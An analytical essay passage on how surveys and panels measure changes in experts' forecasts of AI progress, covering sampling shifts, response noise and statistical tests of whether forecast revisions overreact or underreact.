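The largest jump, between 2022 and 2023, coincided with a change in the sample. AI Impacts had invited authors from two venues in 2022, and it invited authors from six in 2023, with mostly the same questions. For this to explain the whole shift, the added authors would have to differ enormously from the original ones. If they made up half of the 2023 sample, and authors from the original venues still expected 2059, the added authors would have to expect about 2035. (This averages the dates themselves, which is only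 roughly how the survey combines forecasts.)

The strongest known difference between groups of researchers isn't quite large enough to explain the whole jump. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers with a first degree from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with one from North America. They warn that this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made, although the 2016 survey had found the same pattern. Even if every added author had studied in Asia and every original author in North America, a 49% reduction would bring 2059 forward only to about 2041. The wider sample therefore probably explains at most part of the jump. Comparing only authors from the two original venues would give a better estimate of how much.

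The 2024 edition also drew on six venues. According to Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published there in 2023, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. But the people who publish at the same venues can change between surveys. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies have been publishing less at these venues. If company researchers expect machine intelligence sooner than academics do, their growing absence makes the group's predicted date later, and the fall from 2047 to 2042 understates the real shift.

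Even a perfect random sample could not show whether individual researchers changed their forecasts, because new people keep joining the field. A student who published a first paper in 2023 could answer the 2024 survey but not the 2016 one. If each new generation forecasts earlier dates than the one before, the combined date will move earlier in each survey even if no researcher changes a forecast.

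AI Impacts also asks when it will be possible to automate every occupation fully, which sounds like much the same event as machine intelligence. The 50% year for that question was 2164 in the 2022 edition, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The dates for both questions moved earlier each time, so the trend is unlikely to come from the wording of one of them. But people from the same samples answered both, so the trend could still reflect who took part. In the 2024 edition the two dates are still 56 years apart, almost three times the 19 years by which the date for machine intelligence has moved since 2016. AI Impacts says the reasons for this gap are unclear.

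The question's format matters nearly as much. In the 2022 edition, people who gave years put machine intelligence 29 years away, and people who gave probabilities put it 46 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the shift between any two successive editions, so comparisons over time are reliable only if every edition gives the two formats the same weight.

The survey's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. But people tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump this much when only a few of them change their answers. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If about 15 of them had answered 5% instead, the pooled median would have been below 10%. In 2023, between a third and a half of respondents had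 already given at least 10%, depending on the question.

Grace had found the same problem in 2022. The median estimate was 10% for the chance of extinction or disempowerment because humans fail to control AI, but 5% for the chance of either from AI in general. One person could not consistently give both answers, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes. But different people had answered the two questions, and Grace suggested that the group's true median was close to the boundary between answering 5% and answering 10%.

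### The 49 researchers who answered in 2016 and 2019

Grace's summary of the 2022 survey compares it with the 2016 survey only at the group level. The 2019 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues gives a better view of individuals, but it matched only 49 people's answers.

| Group | 2016 forecast | 2019 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The same 49 people in both years | 2062 | 2076 |
| All respondents in 2016, new respondents in 2019 | 2058 | 2060 |

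The rows probably conflict less than they seem to, because the new respondents were given a less demanding definition of machine intelligence, which should be met earlier. If they had answered the 2016 question, their date would presumably have been later than 2060 and closer to the date in the other row.

Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that the 14-year shift was due to chance, because individual forecasts of machine intelligence vary greatly. If individual revisions have a standard deviation of 50 years, the mean revision of 49 people has a standard error of about seven years, so a 14-year shift is about the largest that researchers would usually attribute to chance. A standard deviation that large is plausible when a few people expect machine intelligence to take centuries and change their answers by decades. The team combined forecasts in a more complicated way, so this calculation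 is only a rough guide.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the recontacted researchers "did not significantly change their forecasts" and treat this as one sign of stability. But in a sample of 49, failing to rule out chance as the explanation for a 14-year shift does not show that forecasts stayed the same. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample makes changes within individuals hard to test, and they recommend following larger groups for more than three years to find out whether the later dates reflect a real effect.

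The people who replied also differed somewhat from those who didn't. Their combined date in 2016 was four years later than that of the whole 2016 sample. Only 14% of those who replied had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't, and researchers educated in Asia gave shorter timelines in both surveys. These differences affect the group's date, but not necessarily the measured change. None of the demographic traits significantly predicted who would reply when the team looked at them all together.

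Forecasts of narrower achievements moved in the opposite direction. The new respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 milestones. The date by which respondents saw an even chance of AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller was 2059 in the 2016 survey and 2034 in the 2019 survey. The date for performing well in the Putnam Competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest, moved 29 years earlier.

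The wording of these questions had also changed, but in a way that makes the earlier dates more convincing. The 2016 survey asked when a milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year if it chose to. The 2019 survey asked when somebody would actually achieve it and make the result public, which can't happen before it is feasible. The new wording should therefore have produced later dates, so Zhang and colleagues argue that the earlier dates must mean researchers' beliefs had changed. The wording can't explain the earlier dates, but the two surveys had different respondents, and whether the overall difference was statistically significant depended on the test.

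Among new respondents in 2019, forecasts of the milestones also did not correlate significantly with forecasts of human-level machine intelligence. For example, someone who expected an AI novelist soon was not noticeably more likely to expect machines to match humans at almost everything soon. A panel that tracked only forecasts of human-level AI could therefore miss large changes in experts' views on particular abilities.

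### What changed between LEAP's first and eighth waves

LEAP's first repeated question, about the size of AI's impact by 2040, has a larger matched group and a shorter gap between waves. In both waves, members divided their probability among the levels of Nate Silver's scale. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates each person's expected level by multiplying each level by the probability they gave it and adding the results.

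| Group | First wave | Eighth wave | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

An increase of 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for instance from electricity's level to agriculture's. The average expert now gives a 35% chance to electricity's level, which the scale calls a "technology of the century", 24% to agriculture's level and 11% to the top level.

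The institute's summary gives no standard errors, but the shares of people who rose or fell by more than one level, 15% and 11%, allow a rough calculation of them. If revisions follow a bell curve, the first cut-off lies 1.04 standard deviations above the mean and the second 1.23 below it. The cut-offs are two levels apart, so

standard deviation = 2 / (1.04 + 1.23) ≈ 0.88 levels

standard error of the mean change = 0.88 / √264 ≈ 0.05 levels

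At most about 60 of the 264 matched experts and superforecasters can be superforecasters, because only 60 took part at the start. Assuming 204 experts and 60 superforecasters, with the same spread in both groups, the 95% range for the mean change is roughly 0.08 to 0.32 for experts and 0.17 to 0.61 for superforecasters. Neither range includes zero, so unrelated individual errors are unlikely to explain the increase in either group. The institute also points to the larger increase among superforecasters, but the difference of 0.19 between the groups has a margin of error of about 0.25, so it could easily be chance.

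The bell curve fits the published figures poorly. It implies a mean change of about 0.08 (1 − 1.04 × 0.88), but the true mean for the 264 people must lie between the experts' 0.20 and the superforecasters' 0.39. Rounding in the published percentages could raise the implied mean only to about 0.11.

The increase may have come mainly from many people becoming slightly more impressed by AI. Suppose those who moved by more than one level moved by 1.5 levels on average, whether up or down. Together they would add only 0.06 to the mean change (0.15 × 1.5 − 0.11 × 1.5). With 60 superforecasters, the mean change for all 264 people would be about 0.24, so the 74% who moved by one level or less must have raised their forecasts by about a quarter of a level on average. The figures would also fit if those who made large upward revisions moved much further than those who made large downward ones.

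The mismatch may also arise because the institute included members of the public in these shares, which it gives for "participants" in a passage that also reports the public's change. If 1,000 members of the public answered both waves, the mean change for experts and the public combined would be about 0.11, close to what the shares imply. In that case, the shares and the standard deviation calculated from them would mostly describe the public. Estimates of how many experts made large revisions, including the worst-case ranges that allow for people who left, would then be unreliable. The experts' mean change of 0.20 would still be correct, but its margin of error would be less certain.

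The institute also reports which level each person considered most likely. The share of matched experts who chose electricity's level rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved up to electricity's level from the one below, a "technology of the decade". A tiny revision can change which level a person considers most likely, so these changes can sound more dramatic than those in the averages. Someone who gave 34% to the lower level and 33% to the higher one would reverse their order by moving one percentage point between them. The rise among experts is also a net change, so at least 15% of them must have changed their most likely level, but the number could be much higher if many moved in opposite directions.

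The public's average rose only slightly, which makes it less likely that some feature of the survey pushed everyone's answers upward, since that should have raised the public's average about as much as the experts'. The experts' rise could still reflect an error that affected only specialists, such as a burst of excitement about news that most people hadn't followed. The panel's own results may also have influenced later answers. Superforecasters started 0.36 of a level below the experts and ended 0.17 below them, possibly because they read the published forecasts and moved towards them. They might equally have found the same evidence persuasive a little later than the experts did.

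It is much less certain whether and how individual experts changed their minds. If the standard deviation of 0.88 applies to them, very different patterns of opinion change would produce similar shares.

| What happened | Rose by more than one level | Fell by more than one level |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's belief changed, and all revisions were response error | 13% | 13% |
| Everyone's belief rose by exactly 0.20, and the rest was response error | 18% | 9% |
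| Reported by the institute | 15% | 11% |

The reported shares lie between those in the first two rows, but they could also occur if every revision were sincere. In the second row's scenario, everyone has become more impressed by AI, including the 9% whose forecasts fell by more than a level. With only two waves and no retest, the institute can't tell whether the 11% who reported a large fall had really changed their minds. The results are therefore good evidence that the average view among these members rose a little, but poor evidence about which members drove the change.

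The Forecasting Research Institute has since moved on to major risks from AI and AI's possible benefits. It reports no second repeated question among the main findings of the tenth wave, which ended on 7 July 2026. The published comparison of matched LEAP members therefore covers only one question.

### Forecasters who publish their revisions

A few people revise their forecasts in public far more often than any panel has asked its members to. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts forecasts from 13 of them, along with those of FutureSearch itself and Metaculus, a forecasting website. The chart includes people who had published at least two precise forecasts with some measure of uncertainty, among them Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and independent researchers such as Ajeya Cotra.

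Most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several then moved them later, including Amodei, Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community. Benjamin Todd was the only person on the chart who moved to an earlier date during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast, including the post's author, moved to an earlier date.

A panel with widely spaced waves could miss such a reversal. LEAP asked its repeated question in the middle of 2025 and again the following spring. If its experts became more sceptical in the autumn and changed back in the new year, comparing the two waves would show only the net change over nine months. LEAP's experts may not have followed this path, since the question was about AI's impact rather than its arrival date.

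In its chart, FutureSearch rounds the dates of the forecasts to four points in time. It also says that the chart's shared definition of the target, the automation of most purely cognitive work, is a stretch for some of the forecasters. The chart can include only published forecasts, and forecasters who reconsider but keep their view have little to announce, so public revisions probably exaggerate how often people change their minds. A panel would also record the unchanged answers.

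The forecasters also influence each other, which makes their agreement in early 2026 weaker evidence than it looks. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of how quickly AI is increasing software engineers' productivity partly reflects the judgment of two colleagues, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who also appear on the chart. If they revise their views and Kokotajlo follows, the chart will show three people moving in the same direction, although Kokotajlo has learned little except that the other two moved.

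Kokotajlo and Lifland are unusually open about why they change their forecasts. Both work at the AI Futures Project, a group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier in early 2026, when Kokotajlo subtitled an update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" By the summer they had moved them slightly earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update from November 2026, whose title describes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, as likely in 2027 after all.

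Some of the group's largest revisions had little to do with news. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A major reason was that the team now expected AI systems that can't yet fully automate coding to speed up AI research less. It had reconsidered how to reason from what it knew, which can be a real change of belief even without news.

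But a model's result may not match its author's belief. The earlier model gave December 2028 as the median date for a "superhuman coder", while Lifland's own median was 2030. He had distrusted the model because it might have left something out. Someone who followed only the two models would see a delay of several years, but Lifland's own forecast had already included part of it.

The group revised its forecasts in the summer of 2026 for several reasons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead began using company revenue and engineers' productivity to predict the automation of coding, alongside the length of the tasks that AI can complete. They also corrected a mistake in the old model, which had allowed no time for training new systems after researchers discovered better methods. Lifland raised one of his estimates because of new measurements of how well AI systems judge which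 research ideas are promising. A chart of their forecast dates would show the combined effect of the new evidence, the different methods and the correction.

They also clarified the question they were answering. Some of them had assumed that nothing would slow AI development, while their published notes implied that they had allowed for obstacles such as government restrictions. All their later forecasts would assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of some milestone by 2030 if nobody intervenes, and a 20% chance that a government delays it beyond that date. Their overall forecast is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. If they stop counting the possible delay, their published forecast rises to 50%, although they have learned nothing new about AI or governments.

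## Testing whether revisions are the right size

In 2025 the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 it changed them to earlier ones. The evidence may have changed direction, or the group may have overreacted both times. Nobody knows how far each piece of AI news should have moved a forecast, so we can't check the group's revisions against correct ones. Economists face the same problem with forecasts of inflation and growth, and have developed tests that don't require a correct answer for each revision. Some use only the forecasts, while others also use the eventual outcome.

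### Why a rational forecaster can't predict the next revision

A rational forecast already allows for what the forecaster expects to learn. If someone who forecasts 40% is confident that next month's news will move them to 50%, they should forecast 50% today. Their forecast should therefore equal the average of the forecasts they might hold next month, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

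For example, the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads starts at 25%. After the first toss, it is 50% if the coin landed heads and 0% if it landed tails, which averages 25%. If the first toss was heads, the second toss moves the probability from 50% to either 100% or 0%, which averages 50%. The forecaster knows that a revision is coming and how large it could be, but the expected change is zero.

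Rises and falls in a forecast don't have to be equally likely. A forecast of 5% on the day before an event is settled will probably fall by 5 points, but it has a 1-in-20 chance of rising by 95, so the expected change is zero.

### How a forecast should fall when nothing happens

The same reasoning explains why many forecasts for a fixed date should drift downwards. If an event has a constant 5% chance of happening each year, the probability that it happens within n years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. A forecaster who believes this, and is asked about the end of 2040, should give a lower probability each year that the event hasn't happened, because n, the number of years left, is smaller.

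| Start of year | Years left | Probability by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 15 | 54% |
| 2027 | 14 | 51% |
| 2031 | 10 | 40% |
| 2036 | 5 | 23% |
| 2040 | 1 | 5% |

The forecast falls by about 31 points in ten years although the forecaster's view of the event has stayed the same. It is still a martingale. In 2026, there is a 5% chance that the event happens and the forecast rises to 100%, and a 95% chance that it doesn't and the forecast falls to 51%. The average weighted by those chances is 54%, which equals the 2026 forecast. But researchers who drop a question once the event has happened will see only the falls, and may wrongly conclude that the forecasters were overconfident.

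A forecaster who gives the same answer after an uneventful year has therefore become slightly more convinced. Someone who still says 54% in 2027 implies a yearly chance of about 5.3%.

The right amount of drift depends on when a person thinks the event is likely. Someone who considers it impossible before 2035 has no reason to lower their forecast until then, but someone unsure of the yearly chance should lower theirs faster than the table shows, because each year without the event is evidence that the chance is low. Researchers can estimate each person's drift by asking about several dates, as LEAP sometimes does. Suppose a member gives 10% for the end of 2027 and 60% for the end of 2040. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2027, their 2040 forecast should fall to (0.60 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 56%. If they still answer 60% in 2028, they have in effect raised their forecast by 4 points.

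### Comparing movement with uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned the martingale property into a test of whether people change their forecasts too much or too little. They measure movement by squaring each change in a person's probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. On average, a rational person's movement equals the fall in their uncertainty, because people should change their minds only as they learn something.

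The proof takes a line of algebra. If a forecast changes from p to q, then

movement − fall in uncertainty = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

When the forecast is p, the first bracket on the right is fixed. By the martingale property, the average of q is p, so the second bracket averages zero, and so does the product. The same is true of every later revision, so the totals are also equal on average.

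The coin tosses show how this works. Initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16, and it always ends at zero.

| Tosses | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Average | | 3/16 |

No single row has a movement of 3/16, so the equality can't show whether one person's few revisions were the right size. But a large enough total movement is still suspicious. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of exceeding a movement of 2.69 before the question is settled. A forecaster would have to swing between 30% and 70% about 17 times to exceed that total. LEAP's yearly questions allow each member only two revisions in three years, so researchers will have to pool many people and questions.

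Too little movement is even harder to prove from one person's answers. A rational forecaster may lower their probability in tiny steps as time passes without the event, and the squares of those steps add up to almost nothing.

The excess is positive when forecasts tend to return towards 50% and negative when they tend to move away from it. Several familiar mistakes cause one pattern or the other. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance, then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a 50% chance.

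| How the person updates | New probability | Usual effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 50% | None |
| Gives the evidence double weight (overreaction) | 80% | Too much movement |
| Gives the evidence half weight (underreaction) | 33% | Too little movement |
| Gives the earlier belief half weight (base-rate neglect) | 67% | Too much movement |
| Gives the earlier belief double weight (confirmation bias) | 20% | Too little movement |

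The weights apply to log odds, so giving the evidence double weight multiplies the odds by 16 instead of four.

For LEAP's question about AI's impact on society, researchers can use a version of the test for more than two outcomes that adds up the movement and uncertainty for every level of the scale. To test forecasts of a quantity, they also need to know how unsure the forecaster was. A revision from 18% of work hours to 30% and back might be reasonable for someone very unsure of the figure but strange for someone nearly certain. For these forecasts, expected movement equals the expected fall in variance, and researchers could roughly estimate that fall from the percentiles LEAP collects.

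### What the movement test has found

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters chose their questions. The organisers encouraged them to keep their answers up to date and paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. Uncertainty fell by an average of 0.0683 per revision, and movement exceeded that by 0.0137, or 20%. About 64% of the forecasters moved too much by this measure.

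People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to have the same problem in the second half. The correlation was 0.23 across everyone, but 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average, whose scores were less affected by chance. Augenblick and Rabin take this as a sign that excess movement is a stable personal trait. That trait could be a tendency to overreact or a habit of answering carelessly.

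Augenblick and Rabin also tested forecasts that don't come from surveys. An algorithm's estimates of the chance of winning during baseball games moved 7% too little, over about 926,000 forecasts. The algorithm looks up how often teams won from similar positions in earlier seasons. A method like this can fail the test because the game has changed or because it doesn't account for how the position arose. The odds on the betting exchange Betfair moved 4.6% too much. Removing very small trades cut the excess to 1.2%, so some of the apparent excess was trading noise.

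A forecaster can pass the test without having good judgment. Someone who never reads the news and never revises a forecast can pass until the outcome is known, and someone who misses some evidence but handles the rest correctly also passes. The test also can't detect a mistaken revision that starts from exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

### How much noise adds

Response error makes rational people seem to change their minds too much. If the errors in different waves are unrelated and have variance σ², they add 2σ² to the average squared change in each interval, because every change contains the errors from both the old answer and the new one. But noise hardly affects the measured fall in uncertainty. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to language models, points out that errors lower measured uncertainty by the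 same amount at the start and at the end, so the effect cancels.

Small errors add up over many waves. If a typical answer is wrong by 5 points, σ² is 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and eight intervals add 8 × 2 × 0.0025 = 0.04 to movement. Going from 50% to 60% lowers uncertainty by only 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. If a panel of rational experts reduced their uncertainty by 0.01 on average, their real movement would also average 0.01, but researchers would measure 0.05, and the experts would appear to change their minds five times as much as they should.

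The same noise would matter much less if the question had been settled. A forecaster who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer reduces their uncertainty by 0.25, so an extra 0.04 of movement is an excess of 16%. In a simulation by Augenblick and Rabin with 20 revisions before the outcome, forecasters at 50% gave answers within 5 points of their real belief 95% of the time, and the excess was 2%. When the errors were twice as large, the excess was 8%. The movement test therefore suits questions that resolve within a few months or years. Forecasts for 2040 may stay near the middle of the scale for a decade, while each wave adds more noise.

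Augenblick and Rabin considered whether response error alone could have produced the 20% excess among the geopolitical forecasters. They calculated that the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 points for forecasts near 50%, or about 8 points on average, and judged this implausibly high. Errors of that size would not be unusual in an ordinary survey, however. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 8-point error means a reliability of about 0.9, which is better than most opinion questions achieve. Augenblick and Rabin's conclusion is more convincing for people who choose when to update, because they can leave an old forecast in place if they see no reason to change it, whereas members of a scheduled panel must give a new number in every wave.

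Noise also affects a simpler test of whether people's present forecasts predict their next revision. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses it to measure how strongly language models stick to their existing beliefs. The slope of revisions on present forecasts is zero for a rational forecaster, positive if high forecasts tend to rise further, and negative if they tend to fall. But if nobody's belief changes and the question has a reliability of 0.8, regression to the mean makes the slope −0.2, so careless experts appear to overreact.

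### Using revisions to predict later revisions and errors

In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus called a forecast weakly efficient if its past revisions don't help predict its later revisions or its errors. He examined forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests successive revisions went in the same direction more often than they would in an efficient forecast. For example, a forecaster who should go straight from 2% to 4% might go to 3% first and to 4% in the next round, which makes the second revision predictable from the first.

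Later work compares each revision with the error that remains:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × revision + remainder

If b is zero, revisions don't predict errors. If b is positive, the outcome tends to lie further in the direction of the revision, so the forecast didn't move far enough. If b is negative, it moved too far.

*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) applied this test to the average forecasts of professional economists and other groups. For American inflation, b was 1.2, so when the average forecast rose by one point, the outcome tended to be 1.2 points above the new forecast. In the paper's model, the average therefore takes in about 45% of new information each quarter, or 1/(1 + 1.2). The paper doesn't conclude that anyone was irrational, because the average can move too slowly even when every economist updates correctly,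 if each sees only part of the evidence or sees it imperfectly.

Testing whether individuals update correctly requires each person's forecasts. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) ran the regression on both the group's forecasts and individuals' forecasts, using 22 series from two American surveys, each with around 40 forecasters at a time. The coefficient was positive for the group in 17 series and negative for individuals in 14.

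| Forecast | b for the group average | b for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |

The table uses the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the older of the two surveys. For each point an individual raised a forecast of nominal GDP growth, the outcome was on average 0.22 points lower relative to the new forecast. But for each point the group's average forecast rose, the outcome was 0.56 points higher relative to that average. Unemployment was one of the exceptions, where both the group and its members seem to have revised their forecasts too little.

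### How a group can underreact while its members overreact

These results can both be true when people have different information. For example, each member of a large panel forecasting next year's growth in AI spending might have one clue from their own work. The clues are unreliable, so one that suggests a 10-point rise justifies raising the forecast by only 4 points, but the members overreact and raise it by 6.

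In a year when growth turns out 10 points higher than everyone expected, some clues are too high and others too low, but they average 10. The average forecast therefore rises by 6 points and is still 4 points too low. The coefficient is 4/6, or 0.67, so the group has underreacted. It should have raised its forecast by the full 10 points, because the average of many clues is far more reliable than any one of them.

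The individual results look different. A member whose clue points to a rise of 20 points raises their forecast by 12, although only 8 is justified. In years when a member sees such a clue, the outcome averages 4 points below the new forecast, so the coefficient is −4/12, or −0.33. Members trust their own clues too much and don't respond to clues they never saw.

Bordalo and colleagues estimate that professional forecasters overreact to news by about 50%, as in this example. The explanation may be less relevant to AI experts, who all read about the same model releases. If everyone overreacts to the same evidence, the group overreacts too. But lab employees, economists and policy researchers also have information of their own, so a slow-moving LEAP median would not prove that the members are slow to update.

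Economists still disagree about whether individuals revise their forecasts too much or too little. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* (2024) also finds that their revisions are too large, while Fuhrer, using the same survey of professional forecasters and two others, finds that people significantly underreact to new information. The kind of task may explain part of the disagreement. In the experiments in *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026), people underreacted to signals when judging an underlying state, but overreacted to the same signals when forecasting an outcome. A question about AI in 2040 involves both tasks, since experts have to judge how well present methods work and then forecast where they will lead.

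*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. Experts on an AI panel could do both, overreacting to monthly product launches and underreacting to a rare breakthrough. If researchers pooled all the revisions, the two errors might cancel out and the revisions would appear to be the right size.

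### Overreaction or response error?

A serious problem with all these tests is that they can't distinguish overreaction from careless answering. Suppose a member answers 40%, then 55%, then 40% again. She may have overreacted to an impressive demonstration and then corrected herself. Or she may have believed 40% throughout and answered carelessly in the second wave. In both cases her first revision predicts the second, and her movement is greater than the fall in her uncertainty.

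Response error makes b negative without any overreaction, because an answer that is too high by accident raises the revision and lowers the remaining error (outcome minus forecast) by the same amount. If beliefs are rational and the errors in different waves are unrelated,

b = −σ² / (variance of real changes in belief + 2σ²)

The denominator of b is the variance of the revisions, of which 2σ² comes from response error. So noise fully explains a negative coefficient if response error makes up a share of that variance twice the size of b. For the coefficient of −0.22 in the forecasts of nominal GDP, that share would have to be 44%. This would be a lot of noise for professionals with economic models, but quite ordinary for people giving a probability about 2040.

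Noise could even create the contrast between groups and individuals. Response error would make the individual coefficients negative, but unrelated errors cancel in the group average, where the slow spread of information would keep the coefficient positive.

Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by using revisions to the forecast for one quarter to predict errors in the forecast for an earlier quarter. A slip in one answer shouldn't affect the other, yet the coefficients remained strongly negative. The check can't rule out errors that affect both answers, such as those caused by a bad mood or a misread instruction.

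Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, estimated how much noise inflation forecasts contain. They separated movements over time that many forecasters shared, allowing each person to respond more or less strongly, from erratic movements peculiar to one person. The erratic movements accounted for 10% to 30% of the average squared forecast error. Most of this noise would have to be measurement error to explain the negative coefficients found in individual forecasts. Juodis and Kučinskas think that unlikely, since some of the noise probably consists of real but random changes in belief. They acknowledge that nobody can distinguish the two using forecasts alone.

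The best way to separate response error from overreaction is to retest panelists within days, before any news arrives, so that changes in their answers can't be reactions to news. If the differences between the two answers have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, their variance is 0.0049, and noise should add the same amount to movement in each interval between ordinary waves.

Suppose that over eight intervals the panel's movement averages 0.09 and its uncertainty falls by 0.03. The excess is 0.06, of which noise explains 8 × 0.0049, or about 0.04. The remaining 0.02 is evidence that people changed their beliefs too much. Without the retest, researchers might have called the whole 0.06 overreaction.

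Some ambiguity would remain. Remembered answers and lasting moods can keep a retest from detecting some of the noise, which would then look like overreaction. Some random changes may also be sincere. Juodis and Kučinskas imagine a man whose view of the economy depends on whether his football team won the day before. If he believes what he writes, he hasn't made a response error, but he isn't responding to economic news either. Augenblick and Rabin would count such swings as irrational, while a researcher who wants to know how experts respond to AI news might prefer to treat them as noise.

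A correlation of zero is ambiguous too. Underreaction makes successive revisions go in the same direction, while response error makes them reverse, so the two effects can cancel out. A panel of experts who update too slowly and answer carelessly could therefore look rational.

### One history for the whole panel

Even if researchers could remove all response error, AI experts would still live through the same events. Suppose 300 rational experts all give an event a 30% chance, and a surprising advance takes them all to 40%. Because each has moved towards 50%, each person's movement exceeds their fall in uncertainty by 0.04. If the research had disappointed and they had all dropped to 20%, each person's excess would have been −0.04. Anyone who treated the 300 results as independent would find overwhelming evidence of overreaction in the first case and of underreaction in the second, although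 the cases differ only in how one line of research turned out.

A standard formula shows how much a large panel helps. If experts' revisions have a correlation of ρ with one another, then for testing whether the average revision is biased, n experts are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.2, 300 experts are worth about five. A big panel can measure very precisely how far its members moved, but not whether rational people would have moved that far on average across all the ways that AI could have developed.

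This weakens a common argument about AI timelines. Some people conclude that experts are predictably too slow to see what is coming because the combined date in AI Impacts' surveys moved earlier in three successive comparisons. Three moves in one direction would be weak evidence even if the same people had answered every time. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely each time, rational forecasters would have a 1 in 4 chance of moving in the same direction three times in a row. Rational forecasters can also have longer runs. The forecaster who expects a constant 5% chance a year has a 77% probability of lowering their forecast five years in a row.

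A long run of shifts is still worth investigating, because slow updating would produce one. But showing that the experts updated too slowly requires other evidence, such as a record of what they knew at the time or a similar pattern on many unrelated questions.

Augenblick and Rabin accounted for shared news by grouping the data by person and by event when calculating standard errors. Their excess was then about four standard errors from zero, despite nearly 600,000 forecasts. They also warn against using their main test on too little data. As a rule of thumb, the total movement should be at least 3, or, for settled questions, the starting values of p(1 − p) should add up to at least 3. That takes 12 separate questions if forecasts start at 50%, and 34 if they start at 10%. Asking the same question every week wouldn't help much, because a rational person's total movement on it averages at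 most 0.25, however often they are asked.

These numbers make the test usable but not powerful. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who gave each piece of evidence 20% too much weight, and checked how often the test detected the error.

| Independent series of forecasts | Chance of detecting the overreaction |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 30 | 23% |
| 100 | 62% |

The test wrongly flags a rational forecaster as biased about 5% of the time, so with ten series it does little better than chance. Extrapolation from these figures suggests that a panel would need about 150 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. The simulated forecasters also received up to 100 pieces of evidence on every question and made no response errors, conditions more favourable than any AI panel is likely to have.

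*Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) recommends combining forecasts of several events when researchers have only a few forecasts of each. But the questions have to be about different things. LEAP has asked about mathematics benchmarks, AI-assisted work and AI's impact on society, and one major advance could raise all three. If the results for different questions have a correlation of 0.2, then however many questions are combined, they provide less information than five unrelated ones. Bordalo and colleagues have a milder form of this problem because their 22 series include closely related measures of inflation and interest rates.

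An AI panel could therefore learn more from adding questions about a court case, an election, chip export rules and electricity prices than from adding five more benchmarks. The best questions would resolve within a year or two, after members had answered them in several waves. These questions would show how members update in general, but people who handle election news well may still misjudge news about AI. The panel would therefore also need AI questions whose answers depend on different things.

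The shared history is less of a problem when comparing members with each other. If the whole panel has seen the same news and one member revises twice as far as the rest on question after question, luck in how AI developed can't easily explain the difference. But the difference doesn't show whose revisions are the right size, because that member may be overreacting or the others may be underreacting.

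## Tying a revision to a piece of evidence

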